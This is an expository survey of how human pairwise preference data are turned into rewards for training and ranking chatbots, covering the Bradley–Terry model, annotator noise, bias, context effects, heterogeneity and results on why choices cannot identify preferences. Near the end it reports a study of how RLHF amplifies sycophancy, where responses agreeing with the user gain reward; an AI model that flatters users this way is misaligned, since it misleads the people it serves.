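# Noise, bias and context in human preference data: when choices do not reveal utilities

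## How preference data become utilities, and what the standard model leaves out

Preference data record which of two or more options a person chose. Companies that build AI systems usually collect them by showing a person two answers to the same request and asking which is better. They use these choices to train chatbots and to rank them. Both uses require turning choices into numbers, usually with the Bradley–Terry model, which explains choices only by how much each option is worth to the person and how reliably the person picks the better one. Economists call an option's worth its utility, and machine-learning researchers call it reward.

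People also pick an answer because it is longer, because it came first or because they skimmed the other one, and different people may want quite different things. The Bradley–Terry model has no separate terms for these factors. When a developer fits the model to such choices, the factors affect the estimated rewards, and the developer then trains the AI system on those rewards as if they measured what people value.

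### From comparisons to a reward model

Comparisons are popular because they are easy to give. Lambert observes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) emphasize in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people also find it easier to state a preference than to assign a calibrated score.

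Collection methods vary. In an early interface from the AI company Anthropic, an annotator (a person who compares or rates AI outputs) talked with a model and had to pick one of two possible replies. Arena, a public website where visitors compare chatbots, also offers a tie. Some early projects asked for a grade on an eight-point scale, from A much better to B much better. Lambert reports that developers reduced these grades to a simple A or B before training, so an annotator who found A slightly better and one who found it far better left the same record. Each choice also depends on which replies were shown, so an annotator may have chosen the better of two wrong answers. Lambert puts a smaller data contract at about $500,000, and money spent on new pairs can't be spent on asking about old pairs a second time.

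A reward model is a neural network that takes in a request and an answer and returns a score. It is often a language model that outputs a number instead of text. For each comparison, developers compute the probability that the scores imply for the annotator's choice and take its negative logarithm. Training adjusts the network to lower the sum of these values over all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because one network scores every answer, it also gives predictions for answers nobody has compared.

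In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often. A widespread alternative, direct preference optimization, skips the separate reward model but keeps the same link between choices and reward differences (Xing, 2026, *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*). Researchers also use the formula to rank chatbots, treating each chatbot as an option and each vote as a choice between two of them.

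### The formula and its free scale

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a person chooses A over B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal rewards give an even split. A difference of 1 in A's favor gives it about 73 choices in 100, and a difference of 3 gives it about 95. The difference r_A − r_B equals the log-odds of choosing A, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of choosing A to the chance of choosing B.

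The model's predictions depend only on differences between the rewards of responses to the same request. Adding the same number to all the rewards for one request therefore changes no prediction, so a poem that scores 3 is not necessarily better than a tax answer that scores 2.

Many researchers add a rationality parameter, written β, which multiplies the reward difference:

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(r_A − r_B)))

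The person chooses at random when β = 0, and the probability of picking the option with the higher reward approaches 1 as β grows. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) applies the same rule to any number of options, so that the probability of choosing each one is proportional to exp(β × its reward). AI researchers call this rule Boltzmann-rational choice. The paper shows that demonstrations, physical corrections and switching a robot off can count as choices of this kind.

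Comparisons determine only the product of β and the rewards, not either one separately. If β is 1 and the reward difference between two options is 2, the log-odds are 2. Doubling β and halving every reward reduces the difference to 1, but the log-odds are still 2. The same change leaves the log-odds of every other pair unchanged too.

Developers therefore usually set β to a constant. This is harmless if β really is constant, since it only sets the unit of reward. But Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, note that a fixed β amounts to treating every departure from the rewards as uniform random error. It makes no allowance for harder comparisons or less careful annotators. Developers can estimate annotators' relative reliability, but according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the standard method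 assumes they all have the same preferences.

Some error in people's choices is useful because mistakes are more frequent when the options are close in value, so their frequency reveals something about how much better one option is. If a person never made mistakes, their choices would reveal only which option is better. Inferring strength of preference from choices depends on this link between mistakes and closeness, and it works only if closeness causes the mistakes.

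### Where the model comes from, and the case for it

The Bradley–Terry model is much older than its use in AI. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, calling its parameters playing strengths, and Bradley and Terry formalized it in 1952 (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026, *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*). Two later lines of work turned it into a theory of human choice.

In 1959 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce started from the axiom that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. This axiom, the independence of irrelevant alternatives, leads to the Boltzmann form, but it can also lead to badly wrong predictions. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, retell a classic example in which travellers split evenly between red and blue buses, and also between two makes of red bus. The axiom gives each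 of the three buses a third of the riders, which puts two-thirds of them on red buses even though half prefer blue.

Random utility models, including those the economist Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, assume that each option has a fixed worth plus a random fluctuation, and that the person chooses the option with the higher total at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities match the Bradley–Terry formula exactly. A larger β then means smaller fluctuations.

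One good reason to use the model is that it has few parameters and standard software fits it easily. Another is that it assumes little beyond what one already believes. Jeon and colleagues consider a person who chooses imperfectly but whose reward is, on average, within some margin of the best possible. Among all patterns of choice that fit this description, the Boltzmann rule has the maximum entropy, meaning it is the most random and so assumes the least additional structure. A wider margin gives a smaller β.

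The maximum-entropy argument justifies the standard formula only if average reward is all the developer knows about the annotators. If the developer also knows that they tend to pick long answers regardless of quality, the same argument gives a formula with an extra term for length.

Studies listed in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) have also used the model to explain how people bet, which parts of an advert they look at and how the brain reaches decisions. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) offers a stronger defence. It reports that a model with a learned β can approximate many known systematic biases well enough to improve the inferred rewards, and that setting β too high was especially harmful. However, lowering β only moves the predicted odds toward an even split, never past it, so no value of β from zero upward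 will fit if most people choose the option that is worse for them.

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) ask whether annotators' answers are preferences at all. They accept that the standard assumptions plausibly hold for many labelling tasks, particularly where one answer is clearly better, but doubt them for judgments of matters such as political neutrality, harm and emotional support.

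### Noise, bias, context and differences between people

Four things besides reward can shape a set of choices. The first three act on the individual comparison, and a small extension of the formula has room for them:

log-odds of A over B = β × (r_A − r_B) + b

Here r_A and r_B stand for the person's considered preference, meaning what they would choose with full information and enough time. The added term b is a pull toward A (or toward B, if b is negative) that is unrelated to that preference.

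Noise is unsystematic variation between occasions that averages out over repeats. An annotator who occasionally loses concentration adds noise. This lowers β, but with enough repeats the majority still favours the better option.

Bias is a systematic pull toward some feature of an option that does not reflect the person's considered preference. Lambert's examples include length, formatting, flattery and the first few words of an answer, which can have an outsized effect on the verdict. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Bias enters through b, and repeats do not remove it. If all annotators favour long answers, adding more of them makes the estimate more precise but leaves it biased toward length.

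A context effect is a change in the choice between the same two options caused by something outside them, such as a third option, their order or the wording of the question. Laboratory experiments have produced many such effects. For example, people choose differently when they read of a 90% survival rate than when they read of a 10% mortality rate, though the facts are identical. Context can act through b, as when the answer on the left gets extra votes, or through β, as when time pressure makes everyone less careful. Sports statisticians have long added a term like b to the Bradley–Terry model to account for home advantage. Swapping the two answers exposes a bias toward the left, because the bias then favors the other answer, but it doesn't expose a bias toward length, because the same answer is still the longer one after the swap.

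Heterogeneity means stable differences between people in what they prefer. No single set of rewards describes a group whose members differ in this way, so statisticians use a mixture of several Bradley–Terry models, one for each type of person, and average their predictions, weighted by the size of each type. People can also appear to have different preferences because they interpret the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive, in which case the two may not disagree about anything.

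Xing motivates the extended formula with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of choosing well against the cost of finding out which option is better. In this theory, the log-odds of choosing one option over another have two parts. One is the difference in payoff multiplied by β, which is now the inverse of the cost of information, and the other is a tendency to pick one option before looking at the evidence. Xing does not strictly derive the formula for observed choices from the theory, so it is best read as a convenient description in which β and b can differ from one comparison to the next.

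### One result with five explanations

Suppose 100 people compare answers A and B, and 60 choose A. The log-odds of choosing A are ln(60/40) = 0.405, so under the standard model with β = 1, A's utility is 0.405 higher than B's. At least four other explanations fit the data equally well. The last column of the table shows how many people in 100 would choose A if everyone compared the answers with β = 1 and without any pull.

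| Account | β | r_A − r_B | b | Choices of A without the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small gap | 1 | 0.405 | 0 | 60 |
| Hidden gap | 0.1 | 4.05 | 0 | 98 |
| Pull only | 1 | 0 | 0.405 | 50 |
| Masked preference | 1 | −0.5 | 0.905 | 38 |
| Divided public | 60% of people always choose A, 40% always choose B | | | 60 |

If the gap between A and B is small, an AI system should give answer A when nothing else is at stake. A modest advantage for B elsewhere, such as a lower cost, would be enough to change the answer to B.

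If the gap is hidden, the system should give A nearly always, even if that means giving up a considerable amount elsewhere. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because the difference is hard to see. Xing's example of the second kind is a response that is fluent but subtly misleading. The distinction matters in practice only when attention is lower for some comparisons than for others. If β were 0.1 for every pair, all rewards would be ten times larger, but their proportions would be unchanged and the system could behave as before. If β is 0.1 for this pair and 1 for the others, a developer who assumes 1 throughout will penalize B's misleading fluency only a tenth as much as they should.

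The two answers are equally good if only a pull favors A, and the system should then choose between them on other grounds. If A won because it was longer, for example, training on the result would reward length and teach the language model to write long answers to people who gain nothing from them.

The masked preference is the worst case for the standard model, because the votes favour A when the system should give B. More votes of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong answer.

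When the public is divided, a system that can tell the two groups apart, or can ask, should give each person the answer they want. If it must give everyone the same answer, answer A satisfies more people, but the votes don't measure how much each group minds losing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) remarks that standard reward learning can act here as a hidden social welfare function, a rule for trading one person's interests against another's that nobody openly chose.

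This last account is also the easiest to check, by asking the same people again. Under a divided public, everyone would repeat their answer, but if all 100 people were alike and each answer were an independent draw with a 60% chance of A, only about 52 would. The check requires records of who voted and some repeated questions.

A stable 60–40 split in favor of A may not reflect a weak preference for A. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a person who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts. They agree that training on such a result can be defensible when the choices vary because the person weighs legitimate considerations differently at different times. But they add that random utility models do not distinguish this person from one who has no underlying preference, or from one whose answers depend on the wording or the order of presentation.

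Model fit cannot distinguish the five accounts either. They all predict 60 choices in 100, so they all give the same average training loss, 0.673 per comparison, and a million more anonymous votes on the same pair would not change that. Comparing many different pairs adds constraints, but Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot separate reward, attention and pull without further assumptions.

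## Why choices alone cannot separate preferences from biases

Xing's proof is one of several results on what an observer can learn from people's choices without knowing how they make them. The earliest shows that choices reveal almost nothing about what people want when the observer assumes almost nothing about those people. Later results show that an observer can learn more by making stronger assumptions.

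### Any reward fits any behaviour

The most general result comes from inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what people want from what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner is a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and it contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, but must still work out which planner and reward function produced that behaviour.

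Any reward function fits any behaviour. The proof is that for every pattern of behaviour, there is a planner that produces it regardless of the reward. If an annotator always picks the longer of two answers, this "indifferent" planner picks the longer answer whether the annotator loves length, hates it or doesn't care.

Armstrong and Mindermann use the indifferent planner and two others to build explanations that are absurd but predict the behaviour perfectly. The table shows all three applied to the annotator who picks long answers, followed by a more sensible explanation.

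| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What an AI system maximizing this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preferences | Indifferent: picks the longer answer whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Perfect rationality | Greedy: picks the option with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the longer answer, 0 for the shorter | Write long answers |
| Perfect irrationality | Anti-greedy: picks the option with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the longer answer, 0 for the shorter | Write short answers |
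| Shortcut | Treats length as a sign of accuracy, because checking facts takes effort | 1 for the more accurate answer, 0 for the other | Write accurate answers |

A system that infers the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. Its regret is the reward it loses by not acting optimally for the person's true reward function. Building on a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann show that whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the worst possible. The person's behaviour does not rule out any reward function, so this one could be the true one.

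### Why preferring simple explanations does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this doesn't work for preferences. They measure the complexity of a planner and a reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that generates both, which is the standard formal version of Occam's razor.

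If a planner and reward fit the behaviour, adding one instruction to their program, to run the planner on the reward, gives a program for the behaviour itself. The shortest program for the behaviour is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest program for a pair that fits. A few more lines of code turn a program for the behaviour into a program for any of the three absurd pairs. The greedy pair, for example, only needs a reward function that returns 1 when an action matches the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't. So the programs for all three absurd pairs are almost as short as the shortest program for any pair that fits.

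A sensible pair is probably much longer, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of the person would have to include such details and specify what counts as rational, which cultures disagree about. Armstrong and Mindermann present this part of the argument as a conjecture.

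The sign of the reward is a problem whether or not the conjecture holds. Reversing the reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward it receives leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds at most a few symbols to the program. So even if the sensible account were the simplest, an account in which the person wants exactly the opposite would be nearly as simple.

But program length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the single character 0 stands for the correct planner and reward, and every other pair takes millions of characters. Occam's razor would then give the right answer. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and limit their result to languages they call c-reasonable, in which the operations that build the absurd pairs and reverse the sign add at most a small number c to a program's length. Ordinary programming languages should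 qualify, since these operations need little more than a loop and a comparison. The invented language does not qualify, and designing it would require knowing the right answer in advance.

It is less clear how small c must be. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits changes the odds by a factor of about a million. In the 2018 NIPS reviews of an earlier draft of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, one reviewer asked for an upper bound on this kind of constant. The same reviewer doubted that sensible accounts are as complex as the argument requires, but found the reply on that point convincing. The final paper gives no number for c. Reversing the sign probably changes the program length very little, because searching for the smallest value takes about as much code as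 searching for the largest. The claim that the absurd pairs are more probable than the sensible one depends on the conjecture, and also requires the sensible pair to be longer by much more than c.

Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't penalize the indifferent planner, which doesn't use the reward and so runs as fast as the behaviour itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex excludes all three absurd pairs, but a pair that uses the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest can still meet this requirement.

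*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later post by one of the two researchers, explains why having endless theories that fit the same facts is a problem for inferring preferences but not for physics. No evidence could favour general relativity over a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. This is harmless, because the two theories make the same predictions and an engineer could use either. Evidence about behaviour also can't change the relative probability of two reward functions that predict the same behaviour, but AI systems that maximize them may act very differently. A commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every day but doesn't really want it, so drinking it is a kind of mistake. An observer could use the same reasoning to conclude that people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, because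 they would want it once they had tried it.

Another NIPS reviewer objected that existing methods perform well enough even though they do not recover the true reward. This is fair when the aim is to imitate someone already good at a task, and Armstrong and Mindermann agree that current methods can do well on many well-specified problems. Their result matters more when a system has to outperform people or act in new situations, because the system must then distinguish the parts of human behaviour to copy from the parts to correct.

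### Comparisons with unknown attention and pull

Armstrong and Mindermann allow any planner, but the problem remains in a more restricted model of human choice. Xing considers only the extended formula, with attention β and pull b. For any rewards and levels of attention, some set of pulls fits the data exactly.

Any assumed rewards and attention β fit the observed choices if each pair's pull b equals the observed log-odds minus β times the assumed reward difference. Suppose annotators choose A over B with log-odds of 0.4, and we assume that B is better by 3 and that β is 0.5. Attention and reward then contribute 0.5 × (−3) = −1.5, so a pull of 1.9 toward A gives the observed 0.4. The same subtraction works for every pair, so comparing more pairs does not help as long as each may have its own pull.

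Real pulls probably follow patterns, some of which are even harder to notice. Suppose attention is constant and each answer has a fixed appeal unrelated to its considered value, for example because its format is familiar. The Bradley–Terry model then fits the choices perfectly, and each fitted score is β times the reward plus that appeal. A developer who checks the fit will find nothing wrong, although the scores misrank every pair where the difference in appeal outweighs the difference in reward. If attention varies between pairs, the fitted scores can put options in the wrong order even without any pull.

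Xing also describes the problem in terms of Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of the data responds to small changes in the unknowns. For a single pair with unknown reward difference, attention (β) and pull, the Fisher information matrix has rank one, so the labels are informative about only one combination of the three, the total log-odds. If the pull is 0.2, β is 0.5 and the reward difference is 2, the total is 0.2 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.2. Raising the pull to 0.3 and lowering the reward difference to 1.8 leaves the total, and therefore the probability of every label, unchanged.

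When attention is low, the developer needs more labels, even if there is no pull and the developer knows β. Labels contain no information about reward when β is zero, and when β is small, the information in each label shrinks in proportion to β². Suppose the reward of one answer is 1 higher than that of another, and the developer wants to find out which answer is better with at most a 5% chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 labels if β is 1 and at least 325 if β is 0.1.

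### Named annotators

Records of who cast each vote help, because the developer can see how different people judge the same pair. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) works out exactly how much they help. In its model, all annotators share the same underlying rewards, but each adds a personal bias, positive or negative, to the reward for any answer with a particular attribute, such as Markdown formatting. The developer has to name the attribute in advance.

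Suppose two annotators have biases of 1.2 and 0.8, and they judge pairs of answers that differ only in that A has the attribute and B does not. If the attribute is worthless, their log-odds of choosing A are 1.2 and 0.8. Now suppose instead that the attribute is worth 1.0, and subtract 1.0 from both biases:

| Account | Value of the attribute | Bias of annotator 1 | Bias of annotator 2 | Annotator 1 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses A |
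|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bias | 0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 77% | 69% |
| Valuable attribute | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 77% | 69% |

Both accounts predict the same votes. The annotators' biases differ by 0.4 in each account, but they average 1.0 in the first and zero in the second. The developer should remove the preference for the attribute entirely if the first account is right, but if the second is right, the attribute is worth having and the annotators' small errors cancel out.

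Ferrara and colleagues prove that, in general, the votes determine the differences between annotators' biases but not their average. They show that all best-fitting solutions predict the same probability for every vote. If two annotators have judged the same pair and only one of the answers has the attribute, then any change in the pair's reward difference between solutions must be offset by a change in each annotator's bias, so both biases shift by the same amount. If the second annotator shares another such pair with a third, the third's bias must shift equally, and so on through the whole pool, provided a chain of these shared pairs links all the annotators. If the pool splits into unconnected groups, each group has its own unknown average.

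The differences in bias are useful for checking annotators. In a test with sixty simulated annotators and two attributes, the estimated biases correlated with the true ones at 0.95 and 0.98. Adding the same shift to every annotator's bias does not change a correlation, so this result is consistent with the theorem.

Training, however, depends on the average across annotators. The language model's input doesn't identify the annotator who will judge its answer, so the model can learn only what the annotators have in common. Ferrara and colleagues use direct preference optimization, in which a penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. At the penalty strength of 0.1 used in their worked example, moving 1.0 from the average bias into the reward multiplies the trained model's odds of including the attribute by e^10, or about 22,000, without changing the predicted votes.

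The developer therefore has to set the average some other way. They could keep the attribute as common as it was in the starting model's answers, or choose a target, such as signing half of all letters with a woman's name. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative decision that the labels do not determine.

### What choices still determine

Choices are still informative. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer can predict everything the person will do. With named annotators, a developer can also measure differences in quality between answers that both have the attribute or both lack it, because the bias cancels out. These measurements cover only the pairs that annotators compared, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* points out, and predictions about other pairs depend on how well the reward model generalizes.

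If there are no pulls (every b is zero), the majority in Xing's model always favours the better option, so we can tell from choices which option is better, but not by how much. Suppose the log-odds are 0.4 for A over B and 0.8 for B over C. If attention (β) is the same for both pairs, the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B. But if attention can vary, A could be better than B by 10 and B better than C by only 0.1, with β at 0.04 for the first pair and 8 for the second.

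*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about people who are still learning what is good for them. Its weakest assumption is that the person has "no regret", meaning that their average shortfall compared with the best fixed way of acting shrinks to zero over time. Under this assumption, an observer can in general learn only which action the person prefers in each situation. Assuming instead that the person's choices are Boltzmann-rational lets the observer estimate the rewards themselves, with an error that depends on how often the person encountered each situation. But the paper notes that this assumption conflicts with the limits of human rationality, since a perfectly Boltzmann-rational learner would need to estimate the value of every action perfectly.

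Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows exactly how the person decides. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that behaviour over time determines rewards only up to a term that depends on the situation. For example, adding a bonus for entering a room and a matching penalty for leaving it, adjusted for how the person discounts the future, does not change what the person does. This ambiguity is much milder than in Armstrong and Mindermann's result, where even the sign of the reward is unknown.

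### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

People act on what they believe as well as on what they want, so an observer can mistake one for the other. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has two particular tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and have calculated that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he does have them. These opposite goals lead to the same action. Similarly, an annotator who picks an answer containing a false claim may believe the claim, or may not care whether it is true.

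*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys attempts by economists and computer scientists to infer preferences and beliefs from behaviour over time. The unknowns are how much a person values the future, the reward for each action and their beliefs about what each action leads to. With 10 situations and 2 possible actions, the paper's formula gives 211 unknowns, but the person's behaviour provides only 10 numbers.

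Researchers can make progress by making assumptions about some of the unknowns. In one study that Rawat and Rust describe, economists assumed that professional tennis players want to win, and used their serves to infer how they thought serve direction affected their chances. Economists can also assume that people's beliefs are accurate and infer their rewards. Observing people in several environments where the same actions have different consequences can also narrow down their rewards if the observer knows how they plan, but Armstrong and Mindermann warn that it may not help otherwise.

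Even when a unique answer exists in theory, the data may be too weak to find it. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, simulated choices between options with uncertain outcomes. The choices revealed how consistently the simulated person favoured options with higher expected utility, but little about beliefs and utilities separately. A person may choose a bet because they think it likely to pay off or because they value the prize highly. Helzner then added choices with stated probabilities, where personal beliefs play no role. These choices make the utilities identifiable in principle, but at realistic sample sizes they left the range of uncertainty about the utilities less than 1% narrower than the same number of ordinary choices did.

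### Normative assumptions

The economists who studied tennis assumed that players want to win rather than inferring it from the serves, and few people would object. Armstrong and Mindermann call such a premise a normative assumption. It concerns which rewards are likely or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and we cannot get it from observing behaviour alone. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is". People constantly judge each other's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Since the impossibility result applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some normative assumptions.

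Some of these assumptions are easy to accept. Suppose annotators choose A with log-odds of 0.9 when it appears on the left and 0.1 when it appears on the right. If the left position always adds the same amount to the log-odds of the answer shown there, that amount is 0.4, and the log-odds of choosing A without it are 0.5. The experiment measures the effect of position, but calling that effect a bias requires the normative assumption that position is not a good reason to prefer an answer. A developer could also measure the effect of length by showing annotators a short and a padded version of the same answer. But some people want more detail, so it is much harder to say how much of that effect is a bias.

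A trusted set of judgments would determine the unknown average in Ferrara and colleagues' model. Suppose an unbiased annotator with log-odds of 0.3 joins the two whose log-odds of choosing the attribute are 1.2 and 0.8. The attribute is then worth 0.3, and the other two annotators have biases of 0.9 and 0.5. About 400 trusted judgments would measure the 0.3 with a standard error of 0.1. Ferrara and colleagues suggest this approach but leave it to future work, and the developer would need evidence other than the votes to establish who is unbiased. Xing's model would need far more trusted judgments because every pair can have its own pull, so judgments on one pair don't help with another unless the developer also assumes a pattern across pairs.

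Developers could also ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, but these judgments are open to some of the same context effects as the original choices. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational choice in a well-known set of gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. Other research found that question order affects how people assess their own values.

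Looking inside the decision process may help. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could tell the two goals apart by checking whether it estimates Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. But this works only if the observer knows what the parts of the program stand for. Steven Byrnes raised the same issue in a comment on a post by Armstrong, suggesting that even a perfect model of the human brain might be useless without a rule for reading beliefs, preferences and biases from it.

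A more modest approach is to assume a short list of possible biases and estimate their strength from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Owain Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with specific planning biases, such as giving too much weight to immediate rewards. The method can succeed if the list contains the biases that people have. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions and enough data will suffice, but they do not show which assumptions would work.

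## What the standard model learns when people do not choose as it assumes

Most developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to the choices they have without listing possible biases first. The fitting procedure returns a reward for every answer, even when no set of rewards could have produced those choices. How far these rewards are from what people value depends on how people depart from the model. Researchers can calculate this gap mathematically for a given kind of departure. They can also simulate people with known rewards and check whether the fit recovers those rewards.

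### Adding up log-odds around a loop

Under the Bradley–Terry model, every log-odds is a difference between two rewards, so log-odds add up. If they are 0.4 for A over B and 0.8 for B over C, they must be 1.2 for A over C, so 77% of people choose A over C. Going around the loop from A to B to C and back to A gives 0.4 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0. Xing proves that whenever the log-odds sum to zero around every loop of comparisons, some set of rewards reproduces them exactly. These rewards are unique apart from a constant added to all of them. Setting C's reward to zero and adding up the log-odds along any path from another option to C gives that option's reward. Every path gives the same total because the loops sum to zero.

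Constant inattention passes this test, because it only rescales the rewards.

A bias attached to the options themselves, such as a preference for a familiar format, passes too, because it cancels around a loop just as rewards do. It therefore ends up in the fitted rewards. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes this problem in a reward model trained on Skywork-Reward-Preference, a public collection of comparisons. Surface cues in that collection predict which response won, so a reward model lowers its training loss by learning them.

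The same thing can happen when a language model replaces the human judge. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers reward models that score an answer by a weighted sum of its features, and finds that the effect of the judge's errors depends on how they correlate with those features. For example, errors that mostly favor the longer answer raise the weight on length, while errors that favor longer and shorter answers equally often tend to cancel out in that weight.

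Choices usually fail the test when attention varies from pair to pair. If A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0, the sum around the loop is β_AB + β_BC − 2β_AC. This is zero only if attention to the pair A and C equals the average of attention to the other two pairs.

A failed test rules out a single reward per option but does not identify the cause, because effects specific to a pair of options and differences between people can both make the test fail. The test also needs loops, so the many training sets with just two answers to each request pass automatically. Votes that rank chatbots against one another do contain loops, and Xing applies the test to them.

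### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

When developers fit the Bradley–Terry model to data that fail the test, the result can be worse than a loss of precision. Xing gives an example with three options, again worth 2, 1 and 0, and no pull. In every pair, most people choose the better option. Attention is low for all three pairs, but much higher for B against C than for the other two. The small number ε sets the overall scale.

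| Pair | True reward difference | Attention (β) | Observed log-odds | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | ε | ε | −2ε/3 |
| A over C | 2 | ε/2 | ε | 8ε/3 |
| B over C | 1 | 5ε | 5ε | 10ε/3 |

The log-odds sum to ε + 5ε − ε = 5ε around the loop, so no rewards fit them exactly. Xing shows that when log-odds are small, the Bradley–Terry fit is approximately a least-squares fit, with each pair weighted by how often annotators see it. If they see all three pairs equally often and C's reward is set to zero, the fit minimizes

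(r_A − r_B − ε)² + (r_A − ε)² + (r_B − 5ε)²

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives 2r_A − r_B = 2ε and 2r_B − r_A = 4ε. The solution is r_A = 8ε/3 and r_B = 10ε/3, so the fit ranks B first although A is the best option and wins both of its comparisons.

B comes first because it beats C by a large margin. The model has only one score for B, so the margin over C raises that score in every comparison, including the one with A. The least-squares fit spreads the unexplained 5ε evenly over the loop, 5ε/3 to each pair, which is enough to turn A's narrow lead over B into a deficit.

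The effect also occurs at larger values of ε. At ε = 0.4, people choose A over each of B and C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. Solving the exact equations gives A a reward of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. The fitted model therefore predicts that 47% of people choose A over B, but 60% do.

The ranking also depends on how often the developer shows each pair. For small ε, A comes first if annotators see A against B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs. Two developers with identical annotators could therefore train their systems toward different answers.

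A similar reversal can affect a whole class of responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example with four responses, where a and b share an attribute, such as agreeing with the user, that c and d lack. Response b beats d in 98% of comparisons, but a loses to both c and d, and b loses to c, all by smaller margins. The average log-odds across the groups favor a and b, but the Bradley–Terry fit gives them a lower average reward than c and d. A developer who checked only the average log-odds would predict the wrong effect of training.

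### Pooling people who want different things

In Xing's example, everyone has the same rewards but attends unevenly. Differences between people can produce the same reversal even if everyone is fully attentive and never makes a mistake. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what they call hidden context, meaning anything that affects a choice but is not in the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity. They prove that if annotators compare every pair equally often, the fitted rewards rank options by their Borda count, the average probability that an option beats the others. The voting rule of the same name ranks candidates in this way.

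The best-fitting rewards must predict the correct total number of wins for each option. If A has a higher fitted reward than B, the model predicts that A does better than B against every other option and wins more than half of its comparisons with B. A's predicted total is then higher than B's, so its actual total must be higher too.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 40% prefer B to C and C to A. The utilities below fit these preferences.

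| Answer | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Average utility | Average share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 70% |
| C | 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 20% |

A has by far the highest average utility, and a majority prefers it to each of the others. But the fitted reward is highest for B, which beats C every time and A 40% of the time. If C were removed, A would have the highest fitted reward. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, where majority preference and average utility rank every pair the same way but the fitted rewards do not.

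The 60% majority in this example could make A come first by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would reduce B's share of wins to 40%. Voting theorists have long known that voters can gain from such lies under the Borda rule, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who understand how their answers affect a chatbot have the same incentive.

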